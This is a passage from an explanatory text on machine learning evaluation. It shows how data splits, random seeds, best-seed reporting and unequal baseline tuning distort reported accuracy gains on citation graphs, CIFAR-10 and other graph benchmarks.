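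Dropping nodes also affects accuracy. Many studies keep only the largest connected component, the biggest group of papers linked by citations. On CiteSeer this removes 1,217 of the 3,327 papers. The removed papers have few citations or none, so a graph network has less information for classifying them. Klicpera and colleagues ran GCN with its original settings on the component and got 73.5% from 120 training labels, against 70.3% for the published GCN on the whole graph. Jami and colleagues used the whole graph and about 14 times as many labels, and their GCN got 72.1%. The three experiments differ in other ways, such as their test papers, but leaving out the poorly connected papers seems to have helped at least as much as the additional labels.

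Sometimes even the dataset differs. Klicpera and colleagues reported 85.1% for APPNP on Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers and 2,879 word features. The largest component of the usual Cora has 2,485 papers and 1,433 features. The similar names make it easy to mistake their result for a Cora score.

### What repeated runs on one split measure

Two studies can also use the same split sizes but train on different nodes. *Graph Transductive Sharpening* (Zaz, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, 2026) proposes a change to the training loss that pushes a network toward confident predictions on unlabeled nodes. For Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, it uses one random split with the Planetoid sizes for all five runs of each model. Its plain GCN scores 84.5% on Cora, three points above the published GCN result, but both the split and the hyperparameters are different.

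In an appendix they note that the standard deviation they report "reflects initialization variance only". With the new loss, GCN scores 75.2% on CiteSeer with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, which measures how much the score varies across initial weights when the 120 labeled papers stay the same. In the 100-split study, the standard deviation for GCN on CiteSeer was 1.9 points, more than ten times as large, so ±0.15 greatly understates the uncertainty of the method's accuracy on CiteSeer.

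The comparison is more reliable than the error bar, because the GCN with the ordinary loss used the same split and scored 72.7%. But 2.5 points is about the smallest difference that one test set of 1,000 CiteSeer papers can establish, and only a second split could show whether the method works well on CiteSeer in general or just with these 120 training papers.

### Splits that differ in how well neighbors agree

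Homophily, the share of a node's neighbors that belong to its own class, varies from split to split. GCN and its relatives average over neighbors, so they do well on papers that cite others on the same topic. If a random test set contains more such papers, these models score higher even though the models are unchanged.

Jami and colleagues measured how accuracy varies with the homophily of the test set for nine pairs of model and dataset. For each pair they drew 200 random test sets, recorded average homophily and accuracy on each, and fitted a line. Higher homophily went with higher accuracy in all nine. For APPNP on Cora, one additional percentage point of homophily went with about 0.7 points of accuracy. Homophily accounted for between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy, so most of the variation has some other cause.

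To make homophily vary less between splits, they sort the nodes into ten bins by homophily, then by class within each bin, and assign them in turn to four parts. Each part serves once as the test set. They tested this with seven architectures on 15 graphs and ranked three ways of splitting by how much the accuracy varied between parts, with 1 for the least variation. The average rank was 1.49 for their method, 2.20 for splits that balance only the classes and 2.31 for purely random splits. For GAT on Cora, the standard deviation of the accuracy fell from 2.0 points to 0.5.

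They also report that the best architecture depends on the splitting method for 8 of the 15 graphs. Among the three citation graphs in their four-part experiment, the winner changes only on PubMed, while APPNP wins on Cora and GCN on CiteSeer under all three methods. The two networks that trade places on PubMed score 89.04% and 89.03% under random splitting, a gap too small to justify calling either the winner. Stratified splits make comparisons steadier, but they hide some of the variation a user would face, because someone who labels 60 papers by hand can't first check how well the papers' neighbors agree.

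### A gain that changes sign

Copetti and colleagues give a clearer case of a conclusion that depends on the split. They pretrained GCNs without labels, using eight different methods, froze them and fitted a linear classifier to the output. They then subtracted the accuracy that a linear classifier gets from their fixed formula for mixing word features, which needs no pretraining. A positive difference means that pretraining helped. The table uses one rule for fitting the classifier throughout and averages over the eight methods. The standard split is the Planetoid split for the first three graphs, and Coauthor CS and WikiCS are networks of computer scientists and of Wikipedia articles:

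| | Gain on the standard split | Mean gain, ten random 10/10/80 splits | Range over the ten | Splits with a positive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | +8.5 | +4.2 | +3.0 to +5.7 | 10 |
| CiteSeer | +19.5 | +7.1 | +4.7 to +9.5 | 10 |
| PubMed | +4.6 | −0.8 | −1.6 to −0.3 | 0 |
| Coauthor CS | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 to +0.2 | 4 |
| WikiCS | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.2 to +0.7 | 2 |

On PubMed, pretraining helps on the Planetoid split and hurts on every random split, probably because the random splits supply about 2,000 training labels instead of 60, and pretraining has less to add when labels are plentiful. On Coauthor CS and WikiCS, pretraining helps on some random splits and hurts on others of the same size. A paper that used only one WikiCS split could have reported a gain of 0.7 points or a loss of 1.2.

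The way the classifier is chosen also affects which model wins. Copetti and colleagues prefer to fit two kinds of classifier and keep the one with the higher validation accuracy. With that rule, the fixed formula improves so much that the gains on the Planetoid split become losses of 1.9 points on Cora, 5.5 on CiteSeer and 0.2 on PubMed. They have not run this rule on the random splits, so nobody knows yet whether those losses also depend on the split.

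### One fixed split, or several

Fixed splits make results easier to compare and replicate. Two papers that use the Planetoid split can compare their numbers directly, while a description such as "random 60/20/20" doesn't tell later authors which nodes went into each set. Jami and colleagues note that some authors described their splits without publishing the code, which makes exact replication difficult. A common split also tests the models on the same nodes, so an easy or hard split tends to affect them all, as the shared 2.9-point drop on Cora shows. An author who ran a new model on a lucky split and copied the baseline's score from another paper could report a gain of that size without having a better model.

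The other reason is computing time. Kipf and Welling reported that training GCN on Cora took four seconds, so 2,000 runs would take a little over two hours. Repeating those runs for each of 980 hyperparameter combinations would take about three months on one machine. On a graph with millions of nodes, even the 2,000 runs would take too long.

None of these arguments requires a single split. The creators of a dataset can publish a numbered list of splits, and many now do. Zaz and colleagues list 20 published splits for WikiCS and ten each for five other graphs. A published list keeps results comparable, every model uses the same labeled nodes, and computation grows only with the number of splits. Averaging over the splits also reduces the effect of luck. If one split typically shifts each architecture's score by 0.5 points, the average over ten independent splits shifts it by about 0.16, and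 the best of a hundred equally good architectures beats the group's average by about 0.4 points instead of 1.25. The real reduction is smaller because splits of the same graph overlap, which also complicates the statistics.

When a dataset comes with a fixed list of splits, scores are comparable only if everyone uses the whole list. Zaz and colleagues ran only the first five splits of each graph, so their WikiCS scores are not quite comparable with an average over all 20. The usual Planetoid download of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed still contains a single split, but authors can make their own list. In 2018, Klicpera and colleagues drew 20 seeds once and gave every model the same 20 splits.

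## How random seeds move the score

Two runs of the same code on the same split usually end with different accuracies, because training involves random choices. On CIFAR-10, these choices typically move the score by 0.15 to 0.3 points, which is about the size of many claimed gains.

### Where the randomness comes from

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. A training run uses that generator to set the initial weights and to shuffle the training examples before each epoch, which changes the batches behind each weight update. Training recipes for images usually also flip and crop the pictures at random. Many networks use dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at every step.

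Hardware causes variation that seeds don't control. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and because they round after each addition, the order can change the last digits of the sum. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured an output difference of 0.003% from one operation in cuDNN, a library of neural network routines. Researchers can turn this behavior off, but training then takes about 15% longer.

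Networks on citation graphs have fewer sources of randomness. A standard GCN processes the whole graph at every step, so it has no batches to shuffle, but random initial weights, dropout and the hardware effect remain. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes a two-layer GraphSAGE on Cora with a single nondeterministic operation. The effects of that operation seemed to compound the more often it ran. Ten epochs took 0.18 seconds with the nondeterministic version and 0.48 seconds with the deterministic one.

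### How a tiny difference grows

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice with every source of randomness fixed. For the second run, they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both networks finished near 90%, about 0.1 points apart.

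A small difference between two runs can grow because training repeats the weight update many times. Each update subtracts *η* times the gradient of the loss from the weights, where *η* is the learning rate. If the weights of two runs differ by a small amount *δ* in a direction where the loss has curvature *h*, they differ by about (1 − *ηh*)·*δ* after the next update. The difference shrinks if *h* is between 0 and 2/*η*, and it grows if *h* is negative or larger than 2/*η*. At 6% growth per step, three epochs of 98 steps would multiply the difference by more than twenty million.

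The loss of a linear classifier is convex, so with a suitable learning rate, a small difference between two training runs does not grow. Summers and Dinneen confirmed this with linear models, which made identical predictions on the whole test set after one-bit changes. With one fully connected hidden layer, the same change produced a standard deviation of 0.28 points in accuracy.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (first titled *Calibrated Chaos*), multiplied a single weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, nearly the same as the 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

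Studies differ on when in training this sensitivity matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes make runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase and that the effect fades quickly afterward. But when Summers and Dinneen kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let them differ, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. The two results are probably compatible, because a new data order changes every later update and so disturbs training much more than a single tiny change.

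One source of randomness changes accuracy nearly as much as several together, because almost any difference between runs grows to full size during training. Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time, with 100 runs for each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points for initial weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for the graphics processor's operations. Varying all four together gave 0.26, but would have given 0.47 if the effects were independent and additive. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a language model's loss, though with only five runs per condition.

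Fixing only some of the seeds does little to steady a score. Any edit to the code, even one that makes the model no better or worse, also changes the score the way a new seed would.

### How far CIFAR-10 scores spread

The largest studies of seeds use CIFAR-10, where a small network trains in seconds. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a 9-layer ResNet with 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each, then with 500 seeds for a minute each to check whether the short training had caused the spread in accuracy. Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. Most recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran eight image networks 30 times each in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*.

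| Network | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-layer ResNet, 30 seconds (Picard's short training) | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 |
| 9-layer ResNet, one minute (Picard's long training) | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 |
| 14-layer ResNet, 500 epochs (Summers and Dinneen) | 100 | 90.0 | 0.26 |
| 9-layer ResNet, 64 epochs (Jordan) | 60,000 | 94.42 | 0.15 |
| Eight networks, new split and tuning for each run (Fregonara and colleagues) | 30 each | 92.3 to 95.4 | 0.21 to 0.29 |

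Fregonara and colleagues drew new training, validation and test images and chose the hyperparameters again for each run, so their figures include variation from the data split as well as from the seed.

More accurate networks tend to vary less between seeds. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.43 points for a 6-layer ResNet and 0.18 for an 18-layer one. Training length also matters. Jordan's network had a standard deviation of 0.56 points after 4 epochs.

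Across 10,000 seeds, Picard's worst run scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a difference of 1.82 points. Picard notes that differences of this size can be an argument for publication at very selective conferences. Two typical runs differ by much less. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 points across seeds, the gap between single runs of two equally good networks has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.25, or 0.35 points. A new network would then lead an equally good older one by 0.35 points or more about one time in six.

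### Lucky seeds and better networks

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and scoring every network on both. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half would also do well on the other. But after 64 epochs of training, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

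Jordan's explanation is that a network's errors on different images are almost independent from run to run. Every run gets the easy images right, but runs differ on the borderline ones. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the 60,000 networks and another by 60.7%. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. With independent errors, the variance of accuracy on *n* test images is the sum of *ε*(1 − *ε*) over the images, divided by *n*², where *ε* is the share of runs that misclassify a given image. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

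Accuracy differs between seeds almost entirely because of which borderline images in this particular test set each run happens to classify correctly. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The corresponding variance is a twentieth of the variance on the test set.

For two CIFAR-10 networks at 95% accuracy with the usual overlap in errors, the standard error of the gap is about 0.19 points. Jordan's results imply that the gap between two runs of the same network has a standard deviation of about √2 × 0.15, or 0.21 points. So most of the disagreement between two good CIFAR-10 networks could be seed luck on borderline images. Averaging each architecture over many seeds removes that part and can establish smaller gaps than comparing a single pair of networks. Sampling error remains from the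 images that one architecture consistently handles better than the other.

Jordan's finding has limits. After only 4 epochs of training, accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images had a standard deviation of 0.52 points between runs, so some of these undertrained networks really were better than others. The same was true when Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, a large pretrained language model, on a small dataset.

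### Initial weights compared with the choice of data

Most repeated runs in published papers vary the initial weights but keep the data fixed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the variation this practice misses. They studied five tasks, including CIFAR-10 with an 11-layer convolutional network. For each source of variation, they used 200 seeds and held the others fixed. To vary the data, they pooled the official training and test images, drew a training set at random with replacement, and tested on images left out of it.

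The choice of data caused the most variation. Initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as data order did. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods, which on average produced about as much variance as initial weights. The total variation was of the same order as the typical improvement between successive published records.

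Repeating only the cheap part of an experiment has a cost. If *k* runs share the same data and hyperparameters, their scores have some correlation *ρ*, and the variance of their average is

*σ*²/*k* + *ρσ*²·(*k* − 1)/*k*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a single run. More runs shrink the first term toward zero, but the second approaches *ρσ*². Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging up to 100 runs with different initial weights was, at best, as reliable as averaging two complete repetitions with new data and new tuning. Varying the data and all the other sources of variation, while tuning once, did much better on most tasks. Tuning once took 21 hours of computing for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the tuning every time.

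Changing the data split can affect accuracy more than changing the random seed, especially on citation graphs. On PubMed, the variance of GCN's accuracy was more than 30 times as large across random splits as across repeated runs on the Planetoid split.

### How reporting the best seed creates a gain

Suppose a researcher trains the same network with several random seeds and reports only the highest test accuracy. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points, reporting the best of ten runs adds almost 0.4 points on average.

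For their 110-layer ResNet, He and colleagues reported the lowest error from five runs. It was 0.18 points below the mean, which fits this calculation for a standard deviation of about 0.16. Comparing the best of ten runs of a new network with a baseline's mean produces this kind of gain even if the new network is no better. If a paper instead compares the new network's mean with the baseline's best run, it can hide a real improvement.

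Choosing a seed raises the test score only if the researcher uses the test set to choose it. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that researchers should optimize the seed like any other hyperparameter, especially for pretrained language models, which are quite sensitive to it. Jordan's results suggest that this wastes computing time for fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, because a seed that does well on validation images does no better than average on test images. Bethard also reviewed 85 language-processing papers and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways, such as using one fixed seed for every run to make the results replicable.

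Picard points out that a researcher who adjusts a model by trial and error is also implicitly scanning seeds, even when the changes make no real difference to accuracy. If someone tries ten useless modifications, trains each one once and keeps the one with the best test accuracy, the expected gain is the same 0.4 points as for ten seeds. Reviewers can add to the effect by favoring the submissions with the highest scores.

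### How many seeds a gap requires

Suppose each of two models has *m* runs, and a single run has standard deviation *σ*. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*m*). As with test sets, detecting a true gap *g* four times in five requires about 2.8 standard errors, so *g* = 2.8·*σ*√(2/*m*). Solving for *m* gives

*m* ≈ 16 × (*σ*/*g*)²

Detecting a gap of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.25 points takes 16 × (0.25 / 0.2)² = 25 seeds per model. With Jordan's smaller standard deviation of 0.15 points, it takes nine. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

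Papers usually report three to ten runs. The table shows what those numbers can do on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.25 points:

| Runs per model | Expected lead of the best run over the mean | True gap detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

With ten runs per model, picking the best seed adds more than the smallest gap that an honest comparison of averages could reliably detect.

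The formula treats the standard deviation as known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the same few runs, so they need one or two more runs per model. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs because they want to detect a gap of roughly one standard deviation 95% of the time, using a criterion based on how often one model beats the other.

Some significance tests can't reach p < 0.05 with only three seeds. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without label smoothing, a change to the training recipe that makes the target labels less extreme. Over three paired seeds the average gain was 1.82 points, but the p-value was 0.25. The test goes through all eight combinations of signs for the three differences and calculates the fraction whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The observed combination and the one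 with every sign reversed always count, so the p-value can't fall below 2/8. Du suggests that the procedure becomes useful from about five seeds, but the smallest possible p-value with five is 2/32, or 0.06, and getting below 0.05 takes six.

The number of runs needed to compare two models on Cora depends on how much accuracy varies between seeds. If the standard deviation is between 0.5 and 1 point (GCN's was 0.5 on PubMed's Planetoid split), detecting a one-point gap takes between 4 and 16 runs per model. Ten runs would then be enough in most cases, and for GCN they take less than a minute. Variation between seeds can't explain GAT's published 1.5-point lead over GCN, because each score is an average over 100 runs. Even with a standard deviation of a full point, the standard error of that lead would be only 0.14 points. The choice of test nodes, the split and the tuning are more plausible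 explanations.

More runs are also needed to show that two models perform equally well. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) analyzed an earlier comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The comparison used AUROC, which measures how well a model's scores separate two groups of images and equals 1 for perfect separation. Given the variation between runs, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods were within 0.01 of each other. Raising that chance to 80% would take twelve runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

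## How unequal tuning of baselines creates gains on graphs

Averaging over many splits and seeds removes luck from a comparison, but not the advantage of better tuning, which is present in every run. Researchers who propose a new architecture usually try many hyperparameter configurations for it, then run the baselines at old default settings or copy their scores from earlier papers. Kipf and Welling, for example, tuned GCN on Cora alone and reused the settings on CiteSeer and PubMed, and newer papers still copy those scores.

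### Why a larger tuning budget raises the score

Suppose a researcher draws *k* configurations at random, trains each one and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. If a share *F*(*x*) of all possible configurations score *x* or less, the chance that all *k* drawn configurations do is *F*(*x*)ᵏ. That chance shrinks as *k* grows, so the expected best score rises with the tuning budget, quickly at first and then more slowly.

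Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, turned this into a curve that authors can draw from a single search. Sort the *N* validation accuracies from lowest to highest as *v*₁ to *v*_N. The expected best of *k* random draws is then the sum, over all *i*, of

*vᵢ* × [(*i*/*N*)ᵏ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ᵏ]

The term in brackets is the probability that *vᵢ* is the highest of the *k* draws. The curve needs no extra training runs because it reuses the results of the search.

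In an invented example, a search over 20 configurations of model A gives 79% accuracy ten times, 81% six times, 82% three times and 83% once. Model B is less sensitive to its settings, and its 20 configurations give 81% twelve times and 82% eight times.

| Configurations tried | Expected best, model A | Expected best, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| 20 | 82.6 | 82.0 |
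| 100 | 83.0 | 82.0 |

In the table, trying 100 configurations of model A instead of one produces a gain of 2.7 points, although the architecture has not changed. Model B is ahead when the tuning budget is small, but model A overtakes it when the budget is large. Dodge and colleagues found published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed if the researchers had used more or less computation.

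Much of a gain from tuning is real, unlike a gain from a lucky seed. The better configuration usually stays better on new test examples, so neither more seeds nor a larger test set will reveal that the gain came from tuning. Some of the gain is still luck, because the researcher picks the configuration that scores best on a few hundred validation nodes. If the configurations' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, and the validation set adds noise of the same size, the one that scores best out of 100 will beat the average by about 3.5 points on the validation set but by only about 1.8 on new data.

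Tuning even one additional hyperparameter can make a visible difference. Zaz and colleagues propose a training loss with a strength setting that the ordinary loss lacks. When they tuned it on validation data for each network and dataset, the new loss improved GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT by an average of 1.9 points on the three citation graphs. With the strength fixed at 0.25 everywhere, the average gain was 1.3 points, so about a third of the gain seems to come from the tuning. The fixed value was also partly tuned, because they chose it from a plot of test performance on the same datasets.

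Additional tuning brings smaller gains, as the formula predicts. Zaz and colleagues also searched 25 combinations of learning rate and dropout around settings that an earlier study had tuned, and most scores changed by less than one standard deviation.

Giving every model the same number of trials makes a comparison fairer, but not perfectly equal. A model with more hyperparameters needs more trials to cover its options equally well. Researchers have also usually spent months adjusting the new model's design, and the number of trials doesn't include that work.

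### Three old networks, tuned like new ones

In 2024, Luo and colleagues tested how much of the published lead of graph transformers survives when the older networks get a thorough search. They took GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE and tuned them over the search space of Polynormer, a recent graph transformer:

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |
| Hidden units per layer | 64, 256, 512 |
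| Normalization | none, batch, layer |
| Residual connections | with, without |
| Dropout rate | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Number of layers | 1 to 10 |

The grid has 2,160 combinations, but Luo and colleagues don't report how many they trained for each model. They used the validation set to choose the configuration and the epoch, and they report the mean test score of five runs with different initial weights. They also retrained seven graph transformers over the same grid, adding the hyperparameters that only those models have.

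The study covers 18 datasets, from a graph of 890 Wikipedia pages to one of 2.4 million Amazon products. The results on the three citation graphs are below, in percent. "Copied" scores come from earlier papers.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, copied | 81.6 | 71.6 | 78.8 |
| GCN, tuned | 85.1 | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| GAT, copied | 83.0 | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| GAT, tuned | 84.5 | 72.2 | 80.3 |
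| GraphSAGE, copied | 82.7 | 71.9 | 79.4 |
| GraphSAGE, tuned | 83.9 | 72.3 | 79.7 |
| Best graph transformer, copied | 84.5 | 72.7 | 80.3 |
| Best graph transformer, retrained | 84.8 | 72.7 | 80.6 |

SGFormer is the best transformer on Cora and PubMed, and GraphGPS is the best on CiteSeer. In the copied scores, the best transformer beats GCN by 2.9 points on Cora, 1.1 on CiteSeer and 1.5 on PubMed. After the search, GCN is ahead on all three.

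The search helped the old networks much more than the new ones. On Cora, the three old networks gained an average of 2.1 points over their copied scores, and the seven transformers gained 0.2. On PubMed the averages were 1.3 and 0.2, and on CiteSeer 0.7 and −0.1. This pattern would make sense if the transformers had already been tuned well, while the old networks' scores came from much smaller searches.

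Recent models can be under-tuned too, and their published scores can be far below what they can achieve, especially on datasets that mattered less to their authors. When Luo and colleagues retrained SGFormer, its score rose by 6.6 points on WikiCS, 7.4 on the Amazon product graph and 8.7 on the social network pokec.

### A tie on the citation graphs

Luo and colleagues report that the old networks take first place on 17 of the 18 datasets. On the citation graphs, first place means little because the tuned GCN leads the best retrained transformer by only 0.3 points on Cora, 0.4 on CiteSeer and 0.5 on PubMed, or about three, four and five test papers.

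Variation between runs alone could produce leads of this size. On Cora, the standard deviation over five runs is 0.67 points for GCN and 0.85 for SGFormer, so the standard error of the gap between their means is about 0.5 points, nearly twice the gap. The standard error is 0.6 points on CiteSeer and 0.3 on PubMed. None of the three leads reaches two standard errors, and the standard errors don't include the uncertainty from testing on only 1,000 papers.

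On 11 of the 17 datasets, the best old network leads the best transformer by less than half a point. On the Amazon product graph, the lead is 0.07 points and the winner's standard deviation is 0.36. The old networks have some larger leads, such as GAT's 5.1 points on a graph of interacting proteins (measured by AUROC instead of accuracy).

The results suggest that well-tuned old networks tie with graph transformers on most of these datasets. They are much weaker evidence that the old networks are better, but a tie is enough to undermine the earlier claims. If attention to every other node had added three points of accuracy on Cora, tuning GCN should not have closed the gap.

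### Which Cora split the tuned GCN used

The size of GCN's improvement is less certain than the tie, because Luo and colleagues may not have used the Planetoid split. They write that they follow Kipf and Welling's setup for the citation graphs, which would mean that split. But Zaz and colleagues, who built their experiments on Luo and colleagues' released code, used one random split with the same sizes. That split may have come from the code, or Zaz and colleagues may have introduced it.

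If the tuned GCN ran on a random split, its 3.5-point improvement on Cora combines the effects of tuning and of changing the split. The copied 81.6% is almost the same as Kipf and Welling's 81.5% on the Planetoid split, and changing the split alone can shift a GCN's accuracy on Cora by three points.

Other runs on the Planetoid split give some reason for suspicion, since they score more than three points below 85.1%. Podstawski got 81.9% on Cora with GCN over ten seeds. PGL's *Easy Paper Reproduction for Citation Network (Cora/Pubmed/Citeseer)*, a documentation page for a graph learning library, lists 80.7% over ten runs. Shchur and colleagues' GCN, tuned over hundreds of hyperparameter combinations, scored 81.9%.

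The tuned GCN's gain could also be real, because the network is larger and trains for longer. It has three layers of 512 units and trains for 500 epochs, while Kipf and Welling's has two layers of 16 units and trains for at most 200. Its best dropout rate was 0.7, and removing dropout lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Even without dropout, it scored 83.5%, well above the original network, which used dropout.

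The tie between GCN and the transformers doesn't depend on which split Luo and colleagues used, because they retrained all the models in the same environment, presumably on the same split. The transformers' scores barely changed after retraining. That is consistent with everyone having used the Planetoid split, but also with the transformer papers having used random splits for their own models while copying Planetoid scores for GCN. In the second case, part of SGFormer's original lead would have come from chance differences between the splits.

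Running the tuned GCN on the Planetoid split would settle most of this question and take little compute. Zaz and colleagues trained 39 combinations of network and dataset in a little over an hour on one workstation.

Their results also show that the tuned settings carry over only partly to another group's experiments. On all three citation graphs, GCN came within 0.6 points of the scores that Luo and colleagues report. But GAT scored 82.4% on Cora instead of 84.5%, and GraphSAGE scored 69.6% on CiteSeer instead of 72.3%. A different random split could explain those drops. Whatever the cause, GAT goes from beating GraphSAGE on Cora to trailing it by 1.2 points, so the ranking of the three older networks is uncertain.

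### The same pattern on other kinds of graphs

The citation graphs are small and noisy, but baselines have gained just as much from retuning on larger benchmarks. One is PCQM4Mv2, a large collection of molecules on which models predict a chemical property and are scored by their average error. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that papers on graph transformers usually copy the scores of two older networks from the leaderboard of a 2021 competition. The better of the two, GINE, has an error of 0.1195 on that leaderboard, while typical transformers have errors below 0.09.

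They retuned GINE with 20 layers and 22.7 million trainable weights, six times as many as the 2021 version. Its error fell to 0.0913, and to 0.0898 when they added input features that describe each atom's position in the molecule. Some of the transformers also use these features. The best transformer in their comparison has an error of 0.0832, so the retuned GINE closes about four fifths of the gap. They add that further tuning might improve the transformers too.

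Tönshoff and colleagues (2023) found in *Where Did the Gap Go?* that poor hyperparameters for the older networks had exaggerated the lead of graph transformers on a benchmark designed to reward the use of information from distant nodes. However, Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) report in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks* that the tuned older networks in Tönshoff's study still trailed the transformers overall.

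Luo, Shi and Wu then ran a larger search. They tuned GCN and two other older networks, GIN and GatedGCN, by varying five optional components, dropout, the number of layers (3 to 20) and the learning rate (three values). They tried only some of the 8,640 possible combinations. At least one of the three networks finished in the top three on each of 14 datasets, most of which involve predictions about a whole graph, and one of the three came first on eight. The researchers also retrained the transformers, but kept the published scores because the new ones were no better.

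This table collects some of these results. The retuned baselines include whatever components the search selected.

| Dataset and measure | Baseline | Copied score | Retuned score | Best newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, accuracy | GCN | 81.6 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| Roman-Empire, accuracy | GCN | 73.7 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 as graphs, accuracy | GatedGCN | 67.3 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| CLUSTER, accuracy | GatedGCN | 73.8 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
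| ZINC, error (lower is better) | GIN | 0.526 | 0.065 | 0.057 |
| PCQM4Mv2, error (lower is better) | GINE | 0.1195 | 0.0898 | 0.0832 |

In every row, retuning changes the baseline's score by more than the difference that remains between it and the best newer model. (The CIFAR-10 row uses a version of the dataset that turns each picture into a graph of about 118 nodes, which is why the accuracy is far below that of ordinary image networks.)

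A comparison can also mislead if it leaves out the simplest baseline. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica et al., 2020) used the same model selection procedure for five graph networks and a baseline that ignores the edges. On three protein datasets, none of the five networks beat that baseline.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues ran a related check on three datasets of molecules, replacing the chemical bonds with a fixed pattern of connections that carries no chemical information. In five of nine combinations of network and dataset, the network did at least as well with the meaningless connections as with the real ones. They used only three seeds, and some standard deviations are above four points, so the individual comparisons are weak. But if the real connections add so little on a dataset, a new architecture's gain there is unlikely to come from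 using the graph better.

The same doubt applies to graph foundation models, which researchers pretrain on many graphs and then adapt to new ones. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues write that these models often improve only marginally on standard graph networks trained for a single task.

### When tuning changes the architecture

Luo and colleagues let their search add normalization, residual connections and more layers, all of which change the architecture by the definition used so far. One could object that the network that catches up with the transformers is no longer GCN, and that the study shows the value of newer components rather than tuning.

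The objection is weak for the citation graphs. The GCN that the search selected for them has no normalization or residual connections. On CiteSeer and PubMed it has two layers, like the original GCN, and differs mainly in having 512 or 256 hidden units and longer training. On Cora it has one extra layer.

The objection is largely right on Roman-Empire. This dataset is a graph of the words in a Wikipedia article, and it is heterophilous, meaning that linked nodes often belong to different classes. Platonov and colleagues (2023) introduced it with several similar graphs in *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, and compared standard networks with networks designed for heterophily. The standard networks did surprisingly well. In the scores that Luo and colleagues copied, the best standard network beats the best of five specialized ones on four of six heterophilous graphs,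 including Roman-Empire, where it leads by 8.8 points.

The standard networks in that comparison had extra parts, however. Platonov and colleagues had added a small two-layer network after each step that averages over neighbors. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues removed those parts, along with a few smaller changes, and GCN's accuracy on Roman-Empire fell from 73.7% to 44.4%. At least four different networks now have a claim to the name GCN on this dataset:

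| Network | Accuracy on Roman-Empire (%) |
|---|---|
| GCN without the added parts, from Bechler-Speicher and colleagues | 44.4 |
| GCN with two-layer networks between steps, from Platonov and colleagues | 73.7 |
| GCN with nine layers and batch normalization, from Luo and colleagues | 74.8 |
| The same with residual connections | 91.3 |

The apparent 16.5-point gain from residual connections is probably too high, because Luo and colleagues removed them without retuning the rest of the network. A nine-layer network is hard to train without them, and a search would probably have chosen fewer layers. The 44.4% figure has the same weakness, since Bechler-Speicher and colleagues kept the hyperparameters that Platonov and colleagues had chosen for the larger network. Both experiments have the problem they were meant to examine, because they compare a tuned network with an untuned one.

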